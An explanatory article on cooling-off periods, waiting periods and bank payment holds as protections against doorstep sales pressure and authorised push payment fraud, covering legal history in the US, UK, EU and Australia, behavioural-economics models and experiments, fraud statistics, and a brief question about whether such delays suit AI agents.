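# Cooling-off periods and payment holds as defenses against pressure, and whether they suit AI agents

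## What a built-in delay is and where these rules came from

A built-in delay is a period that a law or a system's design imposes before an act takes effect or becomes final. Many countries give buyers a few days to cancel certain contracts after signing. Some laws make the parties wait before a sale can close, and some let a bank hold a payment that looks like fraud. Most of these rules address the same problem, which is that sellers and fraudsters often do best when the other person acts before thinking or checking.

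An ordinary doorstep sale shows how this works. In October 1972 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, published a rule on door-to-door selling in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, along with its reasons and extracts from buyers' letters. One couple wrote that a young man came to their home at 8:30 one evening to sell an encyclopedia, which they had not planned to buy for several more years. After three hours of discussion they were tired and agreed to buy the set for $500. In the morning, they wrote, "we chastised ourselves".

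Callers who pose as a bank's fraud team also rely on haste. *How we helped with a complaint about a “safe account” scam*, an undated case report from the Financial Ombudsman Service, the British body that settles disputes between customers and financial firms, describes what happened to a woman named Lily. She received a text message, apparently from her bank, about a card purchase she had not made. The next day a caller claiming to be from the bank told her that her account was at risk and she had to move her money to a new one. The caller knew personal details about her and asked her to compare the number on her phone with the one on the back of her card. They matched, because fraudsters can fake the number that a phone displays. The caller also told her to ignore any on-screen warnings and click through them quickly. When she was warned that the name did not match the account, the caller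 replied that the bank had not finished setting it up. Lily sent £9,225. She learned the truth the following day, when a promised call did not come and she contacted her bank.

Both the sale and the theft depended on getting an answer on the spot. Richard Givens, an FTC attorney who testified at the hearings on the doorstep rule, explained that a salesman can rule out waiting by saying that the discount will lapse if he has to come back, or that he cannot come back at all. When the Federal Trade Commission reviewed the rule two decades later in *Rule Concerning Cooling-Off Period for Sales Made at Homes* (1995), Iowa's Department of Justice reported that doorstep sellers rarely offer a day to think. Lily's caller had even more reason to hurry, since one conversation with her real bank would have ended the fraud. The letters of complaint show that a sale can depend on the buyer not having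 a night to think it over, though they don't show how many buyers were content with their encyclopedias.

### Three kinds of delay

A *cooling-off period* is the time after signing a contract when a buyer may cancel it without giving a reason. A *waiting period* is the time that must pass before a sale, contract or handover can happen. A *payment hold* is a pause that a bank or payment firm places on a transfer before releasing the money.

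| | Cooling-off period | Waiting period | Payment hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does the clock start? | When the buyer signs, or when written notice of the right to cancel arrives | At an earlier step, such as an application or the delivery of the terms | When the firm stops a transfer that looks suspicious |
| Who can end it? | The buyer, by canceling; under some laws also by a waiver | Usually nobody, unless the law allows a waiver | The firm, by releasing or refusing the transfer |
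| What should happen meanwhile? | The buyer thinks again, compares prices and asks other people | The same, but before the deal or handover | The firm looks into the payment and talks to the customer |
| What happens when it runs out? | The contract stands | The parties may go ahead if they still want to | The firm has to release the payment or refuse it |

The difference in the bottom row has the largest practical effect. A buyer who does nothing during a cooling-off period ends up bound by the contract, but one who does nothing after a waiting period has no deal. A waiting period therefore gives more help to someone who forgets or is still under the salesman's influence.

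A payment hold depends less on the victim's own second thoughts, because it brings in someone who was not part of the original conversation. In Lily's case, the ombudsman concluded that the bank should have contacted her before releasing the money, and that this would have prevented the loss. Banks contest such judgments about events that never happened. In another "safe account" case, Santander argued that its customer, Miss M, might have carried on regardless or given untruthful answers. But the bank did contact her shortly after her fourth payment, and the Financial Ombudsman Service noted that she was fully honest and that it was immediately clear she had been speaking to a scammer. Her response to that call is good evidence of how she would have responded to an earlier one.

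Rules also differ on the *waiver*, a way for someone to skip the delay. The FTC's rule allows one for emergencies, such as a broken furnace, but only if the buyer made the first contact and describes the emergency in a statement they write by hand and sign. These conditions help guard against invented emergencies, like the one Lily's caller used.

A rule called a cooling-off period can actually be a waiting period. In a 2018 study of cooling-off periods, the Hong Kong Consumer Council described a "pre-investment cooling-off period" of at least two days that banks must give certain retail customers before selling them some complex investments. This is a waiting period because the customer cannot buy until it ends. A true cooling-off period assumes that the parties can still undo the deal, and lawmakers sometimes have to make sure they can. For example, the FTC's rule bars the seller from passing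 the buyer's debt to a finance company before midnight on the fifth business day, after the buyer's three days to cancel have run out.

### From hire purchase to online sales

The FTC traced the right to cancel a purchase made at home to Britain's Molony Committee of 1962. One of the committee's concerns was hire purchase, under which a customer takes goods home, pays in installments and becomes the owner only at the end. Jeff Sovern's *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (2014) quotes the committee's report, which called the idea of letting one party cancel a bargain "novel and not inherently attractive". The committee also expected evasion, warning that an overbearing salesman might deceive the finance company about the order of events as readily as he deceived the customer.

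Edward Heath, the minister responsible for trade, put the bill to the House of Commons on 18 February 1964. According to Hansard (1964), the record of parliamentary debates, Heath described salesmen who found a housewife alone and got her signature before she could talk to her husband or friends, and said that sometimes the whole family was present and still could not resist. The bill gave such customers a few days, which Heath called "the period for thought and reflection". He declined to extend the right to agreements signed in shops, arguing that the customer had gone there voluntarily.

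The Hire-Purchase Act received Royal Assent on 16 July 1964 and came into operation on 1 January 1965, according to the legal article *Hire-Purchase Reformed*. Its first part, *Amendment of Law relating to Hire-Purchase and Credit-Sale in England and Wales*, let people who signed anywhere other than trade premises cancel until the end of a four-day period. That period began on the day a posted copy of the completed agreement arrived, so a salesman could not use up the time by delaying the paperwork. A notice of cancellation took effect when the customer posted it. By April 1965, according to Hansard (1965), a Member of Parliament was complaining that most goods sold at the door cost less than the Act's £30 minimum, and that the cooling-off provisions gave many buyers a false sense of security.

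American lawmakers took up the idea almost at once. Michigan passed a law in 1965, as Sovern notes, and in 1968 Congress gave customers a right to cancel many credit agreements secured on their homes. A Senate bill on doorstep sales, introduced in 1967, did not become law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) first wrote a three-day right to cancel into an order against a single company, Household Sewing Machine, in August 1969, and proposed a general rule in September 1970. When it issued that rule on 18 October 1972, it counted 33 states, the District of Columbia and at least seven cities with their own laws. (Sovern dates the rule to 1971, the year of the public hearings.) The FTC still applies the rule, which took effect on 7 June 1974 and gives the buyer until midnight of the third business day to cancel.

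Europe took longer to adopt a common rule. It was proposed in 1976, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 1985/577*, and the member states agreed on it nine years later in the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive of 20 December 1985* (1985). The directive covered uninvited visits to a consumer's home or workplace and sales made on excursions organized by the trader. Its preamble cites a "surprise element", because the trader opens the negotiation and the consumer is unprepared and often cannot compare the offer with others. It puts less weight on bullying than Heath or the FTC had. Consumers had at least seven days to cancel, counted from the day they received written notice of that right, and they could not waive it.

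That reasoning extends more easily to other kinds of sale. A 1997 European directive covered distance contracts, which the parties make without meeting. The Consumer Rights Directive of 25 October 2011 replaced both that directive and the doorstep directive, whose rules applied until 13 June 2014. In 2018 the Hong Kong Consumer Council listed Britain, mainland China, Taiwan and South Korea among the places with a cooling-off period for online shopping. The periods ran from 3 to 14 days across the jurisdictions it studied. An online shopper does not face a salesman at home, and the usual argument for the right to cancel is that the shopper cannot inspect the goods before ordering. Cooling-off periods therefore now serve two purposes, protecting buyers from pressure and letting them inspect what they bought, and evidence that they achieve one does not show that they achieve the other.

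### Push payments and APP fraud

All these cancellation rights work only if the buyer can find the seller afterwards. A thief who has received a bank transfer will not honor a notice of cancellation, so delays meant to prevent fraud have to come before the money is sent.

Most bank transfers are *push payments*, in which the payer instructs the bank to send money to another account. In a card payment, the shop requests the money through its own bank. The legal term for a bank or other firm that carries out payments for customers is *payment service provider*. *Authorised push payment (APP) fraud* is fraud in which the victim is tricked into sending the money personally, as Lily was. In unauthorised fraud, a thief uses someone's card or account without permission. Passwords and passcodes offer some defense against unauthorised fraud but do little against APP fraud, because the genuine customer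 makes the payment.

UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), based on data from the banking trade body's members, recorded 248,070 cases of authorised push payment (APP) fraud in 2025, with losses of £576.4 million, up 19 percent on the year before. Unauthorised fraud was far more common, at 3.8 million cases, and cost £703.4 million. The average loss was roughly £2,300 per APP case and £180 per unauthorised case. The law has also treated the two groups of victims differently. A customer who authorised a payment, even after being tricked, is "presumed liable in the first instance", as the Financial Ombudsman Service put it in one decision. Since October 2024, however, British payment firms have had to reimburse most victims of APP fraud.

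When transfers took days to arrive, a victim who had second thoughts the next morning had some chance of stopping the payment, though nobody had designed the delay as a protection. Instant transfers removed that delay. A payment hold restores part of it, but only for payments that look suspicious, because banks handle far too many transfers to question every one. Some holds will be *false positives*, which stop legitimate payments by mistake, and others will come late. In September 2024, a Santander customer, Mr B, realized he was dealing with a scammer only when the bank intervened in a £13,000 transfer. An investigator at the Financial Ombudsman Service thought the bank should have intervened at an earlier payment of £3,000.

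Some APP fraud doesn't depend on rushing the victim. Criminals posing as bank staff or the police took £55.5 million in 2025, less than a tenth of the total, while investment scams took £221.5 million. Some investment fraudsters press people with offers that are about to expire, but UK Finance points out that victims of investment and romance scams can take years to realize what has happened. A pause of a few days will not by itself change a belief that someone has built up over months, so the bank has to use the time to tell the customer something new.

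Doorstep selling and payment fraud sometimes occur in the same case. In April 2025 two customers who had paid a roofing company £16,000 for guttering work returned to their bank branch in Britain because the roofers wanted another £15,000. The company had cold-called them, and they described it as very pushy. The roofers had followed them to the bank in a van and were waiting outside. A member of staff called the police, who arrested the two men in the van on suspicion of fraud. The company had never provided a contract or a cancellation form, and the bank employee protected the customers by taking the time to ask for help.

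AI agents are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as sending messages, moving money or changing files. A message claiming an emergency may also push an agent towards a drastic action, meaning one that is serious and hard to undo, such as deleting data, locking out users or reporting someone to the authorities. The people who build and run agents could delay such actions. But an agent does not get tired late at night or wake up with second thoughts, so it is uncertain how much of a method designed for human buyers and bank customers would work on one.

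## How pressure distorts a choice and what waiting changes

A delay can protect someone in four ways, and each depends on a different condition.

The most familiar effect of waiting is that a strong feeling fades. A buyer who felt tired, flattered or frightened in the evening may judge the same deal differently the next morning. This helps only if the feeling passes before the period ends, so the seller or caller also has to leave the person alone in the meantime, which the roofers who followed their customers to the bank did not do.

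Waiting also gives the buyer time to learn more, for example by comparing prices, trying on the dress or reading the contract. This helps only if there is something useful to learn in the time allowed and the buyer can understand it. The legal scholar Horst Eidenmüller points out in *Why Withdrawal Rights?* (2011) that people often cannot judge a doctor's or lawyer's services even after receiving them, so a right to cancel does little to help them. Complicated contracts raise a similar problem, because someone who does not understand a life insurance policy when signing it will not necessarily understand it a few days later.

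A delay can also give a third party time to check. A relative, a bank clerk or a fraud team may spot at once what the buyer has missed. But that person has to find out about the deal, know more than the buyer does, and have either the power to stop it or enough credibility to change the buyer's mind. A fraudster can defeat this protection, however long the delay, by persuading the victim to keep quiet or lie to the bank.

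Finally, a waiting period gives sellers less reason to pressure buyers, because pressure no longer produces an immediate and final result. This can protect even buyers who never cancel. It works only if the seller loses something when a buyer backs out and can't easily get around the delay. A waiting period does little to deter a fraudster who can talk a victim into signing a waiver or keep up the story for three more days.

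### Buying while excited

*Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2003) presents the best-known economic model of the fading feeling. *Projection bias* is people's tendency to overestimate how closely their future tastes will resemble their present ones. They usually know which way their tastes will change but underestimate how much.

A 1998 experiment by Read and van Leeuwen shows the pattern. They asked office workers to choose a snack for the following week, to be eaten either just after lunch or late in the afternoon. Some workers chose while hungry and others while full. Among those who would get the snack after lunch, 42 percent of the hungry workers chose something unhealthy, compared with 26 percent of the full ones. Among hungry workers who would get it late in the afternoon, when people are usually hungry, 78 percent did. Hungry workers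 choosing an after-lunch snack had therefore allowed for most, but not all, of the change in their appetite. Everyone has long experience of hunger, so experience alone does not seem to cure the bias.

For a purchase, let *v* be what the goods are worth to a buyer who is calm, and *v* + *D* what they are worth to the same buyer when excited. An excited buyer who tries to predict their value in a calmer mood mixes the two. The prediction is (1 − *a*) times the true calm value plus *a* times the excited value, which comes to

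*v* + *aD*

The number *a* measures the bias. At 0 the buyer predicts correctly, and at 1 the buyer assumes the excitement will never fade.

Suppose that *v* is 600, *D* is 500 and *a* is 0.6. The excited buyer predicts a value of 600 + 0.6 × 500 = 900. At a price of 800 the purchase seems to offer a gain of 100, so the buyer signs. Once calm, the buyer has paid 800 for something worth 600 and regrets it by 200. (With *a* below 0.4, the same buyer would have refused.)

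A right to cancel helps this buyer only if the burden of canceling is less than 200. That burden may include finding the form, packing up the goods or facing the salesman again. A waiting period spares the buyer this effort. If the excitement outlasts the period, neither rule helps, because the buyer still predicts a value of 900.

In the example, excitement raises the highest price a seller can charge this buyer from 600 to 900 when there is no right to cancel. If the buyer can cancel, they will do so when the price exceeds 600 by more than the cost of canceling. The seller can therefore charge up to 800 and keep the sale if canceling costs the buyer 200, but only up to 620 if it costs 20. This gives the seller a reason to make canceling difficult.

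Loewenstein and colleagues argue that cooling-off laws can reduce sales hype because a seller who faces costly returns does better when customers buy in something like their average mood. But if returns cost the seller almost nothing, the seller may as well go on hyping and keep the money of everyone who never gets around to canceling.

A right to cancel also partly corrects an imbalance between buying and not buying. Someone who wrongly decides against a tent today can buy it tomorrow, but someone who wrongly buys it may be stuck with it. Over many visits to the shop, one day of unusual enthusiasm is enough to cause a mistaken purchase.

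But the purchase may not feel reversible once the goods are at home. In one experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, people who had been given a coffee mug wanted an average of $6.37 to part with it, while people without one would pay $1.85. The people without mugs guessed that the owners would ask for $4.39, so they expected some attachment but underestimated it. Buyers may make the same mistake about themselves and sign because they think they can easily change their minds. In the worked example, if owning the goods raised the buyers' calm value for them from 600 to 750, the regret would shrink to 50 and many buyers would not bother to cancel.

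Projection bias explains the encyclopedia sale better than it explains fraud. The couple misjudged how much they would want the books, whereas Lily believed something false about her bank account. A night's sleep might have eased her fear, but she would still have thought her money was in danger.

### The economic case for and against a right to cancel

*The unintended consequence of doorstep consumer protection* (Hoeppner, 2014) summarizes earlier economists' arguments that cooling-off periods limit the seller's market power, reduce the problem of defects that buyers cannot see, and give consumers more choice. Market power matters even in a trade with many firms, because the salesman has no competitor in the buyer's living room. The main drawback of cooling-off periods is moral hazard, meaning that people take less care when someone else bears the cost.

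Eidenmüller's test is stricter and would grant the right only where its benefits clearly exceed its costs. The right helps people by stopping them from going through with contracts that are worth less to them than the price. Its costs include handling returns, legal uncertainty until the period ends, and delay in using the goods. In a competitive market sellers pass these costs on, so every customer pays for a right that relatively few people use heavily. Eidenmüller cites research in which 10 percent of customers accounted for 40 percent of withdrawals, and retailers complain of people who "borrow" wedding dresses and evening wear for a single occasion. A right to cancel every contract would also weaken the incentive to think before signing.

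Eidenmüller therefore proposes different rules for different sales. An online shopper who is unsure whether a coat will fit can sensibly decide whether a right to return it is worth a slightly higher price, so the law should make sellers offer that choice, perhaps as two boxes on the order form, but should not impose the right on everyone. In doorstep sales, the right to cancel should be mandatory, because the pressure that distorts the decision to buy would also distort the decision to pay for that right.

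The argument is strong for doorstep sales, but it is harder to limit to them than legislators assumed. Heath left shops out of the 1964 bill, but Eidenmüller thinks sales staff can apply even more pressure on their own premises, and that leaving a shop can be harder than ending a conversation elsewhere. Yet extending the right to cancel to every shop sale would burden a great many purchases that nobody regrets.

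In *The Right to Withdraw in Contract Law*, Ben-Shahar and Posner (2011) argue that a right to withdraw makes sense when what buyers learn by trying a product is worth more than the value it loses for the seller in the meantime. They defend the right as a default rule, which applies unless the parties agree otherwise, and note that American shops often accept returns although no law requires it. Eidenmüller replied to a draft of their article that sellers would remove the default in their standard terms, and that a model based only on buyers' uncertainty about goods overlooks other reasons for the right. The second objection matters more for sales under pressure. Sellers who offer generous returns to attract cautious shoppers are responding to customers who compare terms, which a doorstep buyer at the end of a three-hour visit is not doing.

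Whether sellers voluntarily offer a fair right to cancel also depends on how much buyers trust them. Inderst and Ottaviani, in *Sales Talk, Cancellation Terms, and the Role of Consumer Protection* (2013), compare wary buyers with credulous ones. Wary buyers know that the seller wants a sale, so a right to cancel can make the seller's advice more believable. Credulous buyers accept the sales talk and underestimate how likely they are to want to cancel, so the seller can charge a price based on their inflated expectations and offer overly restrictive cancellation terms. A legal minimum for those terms helps credulous buyers, whereas more competition between sellers can make matters worse.

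Sellers may also change their prices in response to a delay. *Model-based Evaluation of Cooling-Off Policies* (Michel and Stenzel, 2018) adds a profit-seeking firm to the projection-bias model and compares two rules. Under a waiting period, the buyer signs a letter of intent and must confirm it later. Under a right to return, the buyer receives the goods and can return them unused for a full refund.

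The effect is easiest to see with the earlier numbers. Assume now that buyers have an even chance of being excited or calm on any given day, including the day they use the goods. The goods are then worth 850 on average. An excited buyer predicts 1,000, the midpoint between 1,100 on an excited day and 900 on a calm one. A calm buyer makes the opposite mistake and predicts only 700. The seller can charge 700 and sell to everyone, or charge 1,000 and sell only to the excited half. Leaving aside any cost of the delay itself, Michel and Stenzel's formulas give these results:

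| | Goods cost the seller 550 | Goods cost the seller 700 |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | Price 1,000; buyers lose 150 on average | Price 1,000; buyers lose 150 on average |
| Waiting period | Price 700; buyers gain 150 on average | Price 1,000; buyers lose 150 on average, but half as many people buy |
| Right to return | Price 1,100; those who keep the goods break even | Price 1,100; those who keep the goods break even |

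Under a waiting period, only people who are excited both when they sign and when they confirm will pay 1,000, so the seller reaches a quarter of the market instead of half. If the goods cost the seller 550, it earns more by cutting the price to 700 and selling to everyone. If they cost 700, that price would leave no profit, so the seller keeps charging 1,000 and the remaining buyers still overpay.

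A right to return instead lets buyers make the final decision with the goods in front of them, when they know their actual mood, so nobody keeps goods worth less to them than the price. But the price goes up, because the seller can charge the full 1,100 to buyers who are still excited. Neither rule is always better for consumers, and a higher price after a reform does not prove that the reform harmed them.

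The model has one seller and no competitors, and nobody learns anything new about the goods while waiting. It shows how prices could change, without measuring them in any real market. Michel and Stenzel also find that sales figures are enough to tell whether a waiting period helped. For a right to return, even prices, sales and return rates together can fit more than one explanation, including one in which buyers had no bias. The number of buyers who cancel is therefore weak evidence of how much good the right does.

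### Delay in bargaining experiments

Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of waiting, because no seller changes the price and no new facts change the buyer's mind. The usual setting is the *ultimatum game*, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, both get nothing, yet people often refuse very low offers.

In *Let me sleep on it*, Grimm and Mengel (2010) ran the game with 168 students at Maastricht University, half in each of two versions. Each pair had €10 to divide. In one version, the responder saw the offer and decided immediately, and everyone then filled in a questionnaire. In the other, the responder filled in the questionnaire between seeing the offer and deciding, which delayed the decision by an average of 10 minutes and 14 seconds.

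The delay raised acceptance of €1 offers from zero to 66 percent and of €2 offers from 16 to 75 percent. It did not reliably change acceptance of higher offers. Whether the questions concerned favorite colors, puzzles like those in an intelligence test, or social justice made no detectable difference. The effect was large, but each version had only 42 responders and only some of them received low offers, so the exact percentages are based on few people.

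The result supports the idea that a first reaction can fade within minutes, but it does not show that waiting makes people more cautious. The immediate feeling was probably anger at a mean offer, and the delay led more people to accept it. The delay also benefited the proposer. Given how responders behaved, the most profitable offer was €5 without the delay and €1 with it. In a doorstep sale, the first feeling usually favors signing, so a delay should lead to more refusals. But if irritation protects a customer from a bad deal, time to cool off could remove that protection.

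A longer wait did not have a more consistent effect. *Cooling-Off in Negotiations* (Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz, 2008) reports a large online ultimatum experiment with a 24-hour cooling-off period. Some participants bargained over cash and others over lottery tickets for several large prizes, which were meant to imitate high stakes. In the lottery version, people refused unfair offers less often to begin with, and the delay reduced refusals further. Refusals were more common in the cash version and remained so after the delay. This difference between the two versions was particularly marked among participants with lower cognitive abilities.

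A ten-minute wait changed many decisions about cash in Maastricht, while a full day's wait changed few in the internet experiment. The two settings differed in too many ways to say why. Some refusals may express a settled view about fairness that sleep does not alter and that people may set aside only when a large prize is at stake. Lawmakers cannot work out the right length for a cooling-off period from either experiment, and neither involved a purchase or a persistent salesman.

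### Which frauds depend on haste

Axiom Economics' *Using Behavioural Economics to Understand and Prevent Authorised Push Payments Fraud* (2025), a report for the UK payments regulator, identifies four weaknesses that fraudsters exploit. People in need are more willing to believe an offer that seems too good to be true. People in general trust familiar brands and authorities, and they judge a story by how closely it resembles a genuine one. They also make poor choices when someone rushes them into an emotional decision.

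The report grades how much each main type of fraud relies on these weaknesses. The table below shows its grades for haste and trust alongside UK Finance's figures for 2024. In a purchase scam, the victim pays for goods that do not exist. In an advance-fee scam, the victim pays a fee up front to get something much more valuable, such as an unrealistically cheap holiday.

| Type of fraud | Relies on haste? | Relies on trust? | Cases | Losses | Average loss |
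|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Yes | Partly | 131,447 | £87.1 million | £660 |
| Impersonation | Yes | Yes | 25,112 | £101.7 million | £4,050 |
| Advance fee | To a limited extent | To a limited extent | 14,749 | £32.4 million | £2,200 |
| Investment | To a limited extent | Partly | 7,767 | £144.4 million | £18,600 |

Purchase and impersonation scams, the two types that rely on haste, made up 84 percent of authorised push payment (APP) fraud cases in 2024 but 42 percent of the money lost. Investment scams accounted for 32 percent of the losses but 4 percent of the cases. A delay that only let people calm down could therefore help with most cases but less than half of the losses, and it would not prevent all of those.

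These grades are rough judgments based on existing research, not measurements of how quickly victims paid. For example, Axiom Economics rates haste as a limited factor in advance-fee scams because the fraudster often needs several conversations to build trust, yet its example of a fake holiday booking includes a short-lived offer and heavy pressure.

The four ways a delay can help apply unevenly to these frauds. If a buyer is tempted by a fake laptop at a bargain price, an hour might be enough for the excitement to fade and for the buyer to look up the seller. When a supposed police officer calls, the victim's fear may fade while trust in the officer remains, so the victim needs to hear from someone else. In an investment scam, a delay can even help the fraudster by allowing time to produce false evidence that the investment is doing well. Axiom Economics describes how victims may feel uneasy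 after a small first payment, then become more willing to send larger sums once they see such evidence.

Axiom Economics suggests that a bank could also make customers think without slowing payments, by devoting more of the time a payment already takes to reflection and checking. The bank would have to be selective about when it shows warnings, because customers who see one with every routine payment may learn to click past it. Some people already feel committed to the purchase by the time they reach the payment screen and want to get the payment over with, so a warning on the marketplace where they first see the offer might have more effect.

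## The right to cancel after signing, and how often it is used

Suppose a salesman comes to the door uninvited on a Monday evening, and a householder signs a contract for a vacuum cleaner that costs 900 in the local currency, to be delivered on Friday. In the United States, the buyer's right to cancel expires on Thursday night. In the EU and Britain, the 14-day cancellation period starts only on Friday, when the vacuum cleaner is delivered. In Australia, the seller may not deliver it that soon, because goods that cost more than $500 cannot be delivered until the cooling-off period ends.

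The table shows how all three systems treat this contract. The American column is based on *§ 429.1 The Rule*, the current text of the FTC's doorstep rule in eCFR, the federal government's online code. The European column follows *Directive 2011/83/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011), the Consumer Rights Directive, which Britain wrote into its own law before it left the EU. Australia's regulator described the main Australian rules in The New Daily's *‘Telemarketers are using cooling-off periods against us’* (2016).

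| | United States | EU and UK | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the clock? | The sale | Delivery of the goods or, for services, the contract | The first business day after signing |
| When does the period end? | After three business days, at midnight on Thursday | 14 days after delivery, on a Friday | After 10 business days, on the Monday two weeks after the sale |
| How does the buyer cancel? | By mailing or delivering the signed form or another written notice | With a standard form or any other clear statement | In writing or by telling the seller |
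| Who holds the money meanwhile? | Usually the seller, who must refund it within 10 business days of receiving the notice | Usually the seller, who has 14 days to refund it but may wait for the goods to come back | The buyer, because the seller may not take payment yet |
| What if the seller never gave notice of the right? | The seller has broken the rule, but the deadline stays the same | The buyer has another 12 months | The buyer has six months |

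American sellers must give buyers detailed notice of the right to cancel. The contract must be in the same language as the sales talk and state that right in bold close to the buyer's signature. The seller must also tell the buyer about the right aloud and hand over two copies of a cancellation form, with the business's name and address and the last date for canceling already filled in. Buyers who cancel don't have to pay to ship the goods back, but they must make them available at home in good condition. If the seller fails to collect the goods within 20 days, the buyer may keep them.

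The requirement to fill in the address deals with an old complaint. Sovern quotes Christian White, who told the FTC's hearings about buying magazine subscriptions from a persistent salesman in Philadelphia. The salesman had promised that White could cancel at any time, but the company rebuffed White's attempts, and the office address it had given was false.

The three systems differ most in what a seller risks by not telling buyers about the right to cancel. An American seller who never mentions it commits an unfair and deceptive practice, which the FTC can pursue, but the federal rule gives the buyer no extra time. American law is stricter on credit secured by a home, where Sovern notes that the three days start only once the lender has delivered the required disclosures. In Europe and Australia, a buyer who wasn't told about the right can cancel for months, even if no regulator acts. That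 gives sellers a reason to hand over the notice, as long as buyers have some chance of learning about the right from someone else.

Cancelling is also easier when the buyer has not yet paid. An Australian buyer who cancels has no money to recover, whereas an American or European buyer may need a refund from a seller who is slow, hostile or gone. The EU directive does, however, allow member states to keep older national laws that stop doorstep sellers from collecting payment during the cooling-off period.

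### Emergencies and urgent repairs

Some purchases cannot wait. A household with a burst pipe needs a plumber that night, and the plumber needs to know that the customer will not cancel once the pipe is fixed. But if sellers could remove the customer's right to cancel by printing "emergency" on the order form, many would do so even when the sale was not urgent.

The FTC's rule therefore bans any contract clause that waives the right to cancel. Buyers can give up the right only if they made the first contact and have a genuine, immediate and personal emergency. They must describe the emergency in a separate handwritten statement, dated and signed, that expressly gives up the right (GPO, 2011).

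These conditions prevent several abuses of the exception. A roofer who knocks on the door and says the chimney is about to fall cannot use it, because the householder did not call the roofer. Preprinted forms don't qualify because the statement must be handwritten. The description of the emergency gives a court or the FTC a fact to check, such as whether a pipe burst. An older FTC leaflet on the government site govinfo gives the example of insects that suddenly appear in the home.

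The conditions protect customers less when they already trust the seller. Someone who clicks through a bank's warnings because a caller tells them to would probably also write down a sentence dictated to them. Writing it takes a few minutes and leaves evidence, but it does not involve anyone else who could question the story.

The EU's exception for urgent repairs requires nothing in handwriting. It applies when the consumer has specifically asked the trader to visit for urgent repairs or maintenance, and it covers only that work and the replacement parts it needs. If a plumber mends a pipe and then sells the customer a new boiler, the customer must pay for the repair but has 14 days to cancel the boiler. American law has a similar exception for repairs, even when they are not urgent. According to an FTC leaflet (2019), a buyer who asks for repairs to personal property cannot cancel them,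 but can cancel anything else bought on the same visit.

European law also reduces the need for a waiver. A customer in a hurry can expressly ask for a service to start during the 14 days and still keep the right to cancel until the work is finished. Anyone who then cancels pays for the part already done, so the tradesman doesn't work for nothing. The customer doesn't have to claim an emergency to get a quick start.

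Sellers can present a waiver as a convenience. One business in Sovern's survey said it told customers that they could "nullify their right to cancel" and have the job start immediately. Sovern thought this might be illegal. This is only one business's remark, but it describes a routine offer of faster service rather than a response to an emergency.

### Online purchases and subscriptions

Online shoppers have had a right to cancel for years, but many have struggled to find out how to use it. According to the law firm K&L Gates' briefing *New EU Withdrawal Button Requirement* (2026), traders often hid this right behind unclear forms. The Belgian lawyer Stéphanie De Smedt explains in *New EU rules on withdrawing from online contracts* that traders who sell through websites or apps have had to provide an online withdrawal function since 19 June 2026.

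The new rule, printed in Better Regulation's *Article 11a Exercise of the right of withdrawal from distance contracts* (2023), requires traders to label the withdrawal function "withdraw from contract here" or something equally clear. The function must be easy to find and stay available throughout the withdrawal period. The shopper states a wish to withdraw, then confirms it. Lawmakers originally planned the function for financial services only. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, argued for extending it to distance contracts in general, reasoning that leaving a contract should be no more burdensome than entering it.

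Shortly before the start date, Lexgo's *New mandatory withdrawal button for B2C webshops* reported that Belgium had not yet put the requirement into national law, although K&L Gates wrote in July that every member state had done so. The function makes canceling easier, but it does not lengthen the 14-day period or apply to paper contracts signed at the door. The requirement has applied for less than six months, so it is too early to know how many more people will cancel.

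Customers often end up paying for a subscription without making a new decision, because a free trial turns into a paid contract or an annual contract renews unless they cancel. Mann (2026), in *UK PM plans end to ‘subscription traps’*, reports an estimate that British consumers have about 155 million active subscriptions and spend £1.6 billion a year on ones they do not want. Britain is preparing rules that would give customers clearer information, regular reminders and a new 14-day cooling-off period after a trial ends or a long contract renews.

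The government has moved the start date several times. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), it postponed the rules in April 2026 from autumn 2026 to spring 2027, then in August brought them forward to January. The draft *The Consumer Subscription Contracts (Cancellation and Information) Regulations 2026* (2026) gives 1 January 2027, but both Houses of Parliament have to approve the regulations. On 5 December 2026, Subscription Compass' *UK subscription rules January 2027*, a guide from a small commercial site, still listed the regulations and the official guidance as drafts. The rules would cover only contracts made on or after the start date, and would exclude utilities, insurance and other financial services, telecoms and some heritage charities.

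Subscription Compass' *Digital subscriptions and apps* explains that, under the draft rules, customers buying digital content such as films or music lose the initial right to cancel once supply begins, provided that they have expressly agreed to this and acknowledged the loss. An online checkout can collect that consent in a few clicks, so waiving the right will probably become a normal part of signing up. However, Reed Smith's *Enforcement delay and waiver dismay* reports that customers will not be able to waive the cooling-off rights that follow a trial or renewal. Businesses had warned that people would "binge and cancel", but the government decided that protecting consumers mattered more. A customer who cancels during one of these later periods will get a proportionate refund.

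### How many buyers cancel

In 2010, three research assistants working for Sovern telephoned 1,875 American businesses that appeared to be subject to cooling-off laws: 1,735 home-improvement contractors, 100 gyms and 40 debt-management firms. Only 200 (10.7 percent) agreed to answer, of which 175 were contractors and 25 were gyms. The callers put the remaining questions to the 155 businesses that said they gave customers written notice of a right to cancel. These businesses estimated that, in total, they had given contracts with this notice to at least 162,546 customers.

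The businesses were asked what share of buyers cancel within three days, and most put it at 2 percent or less:

| Share of buyers who cancel, according to the business | Number of businesses |
|---|---|
| None | 56 |
| Less than 1 percent | 46 |
| 1 to 5 percent | 26 |
| 5 to 10 percent | 12 |
| 10 percent or more | 5 |
| A vague answer, such as "very few" | 13 |

(The answers add up to 158, slightly more than the 155 businesses that said they gave notice.)

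The table counts businesses rather than buyers, so it does not give an overall cancellation rate. A contractor with 20 customers and a true cancellation rate of 2 percent has about a two-in-three chance of never having had a customer cancel. The owners also answered from memory, and some may have been reluctant to recall cancellations.

Nine out of ten businesses did not take part in the survey, and Sovern suspects that those that did were more conscientious than the rest. Fourteen respondents volunteered that competitors used high-pressure methods or that customers had complained about them. The survey also left out pure doorstep sellers, who had become too rare to find. The FTC's chairman estimated in the late 1960s that the country had about 2 million door-to-door salesmen. By 2012, official statistics showed 6,650 workers in a category that also included street vendors. The survey is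 therefore much better evidence about ordinary contractors and gyms than about the kind of seller that worried the FTC in 1972.

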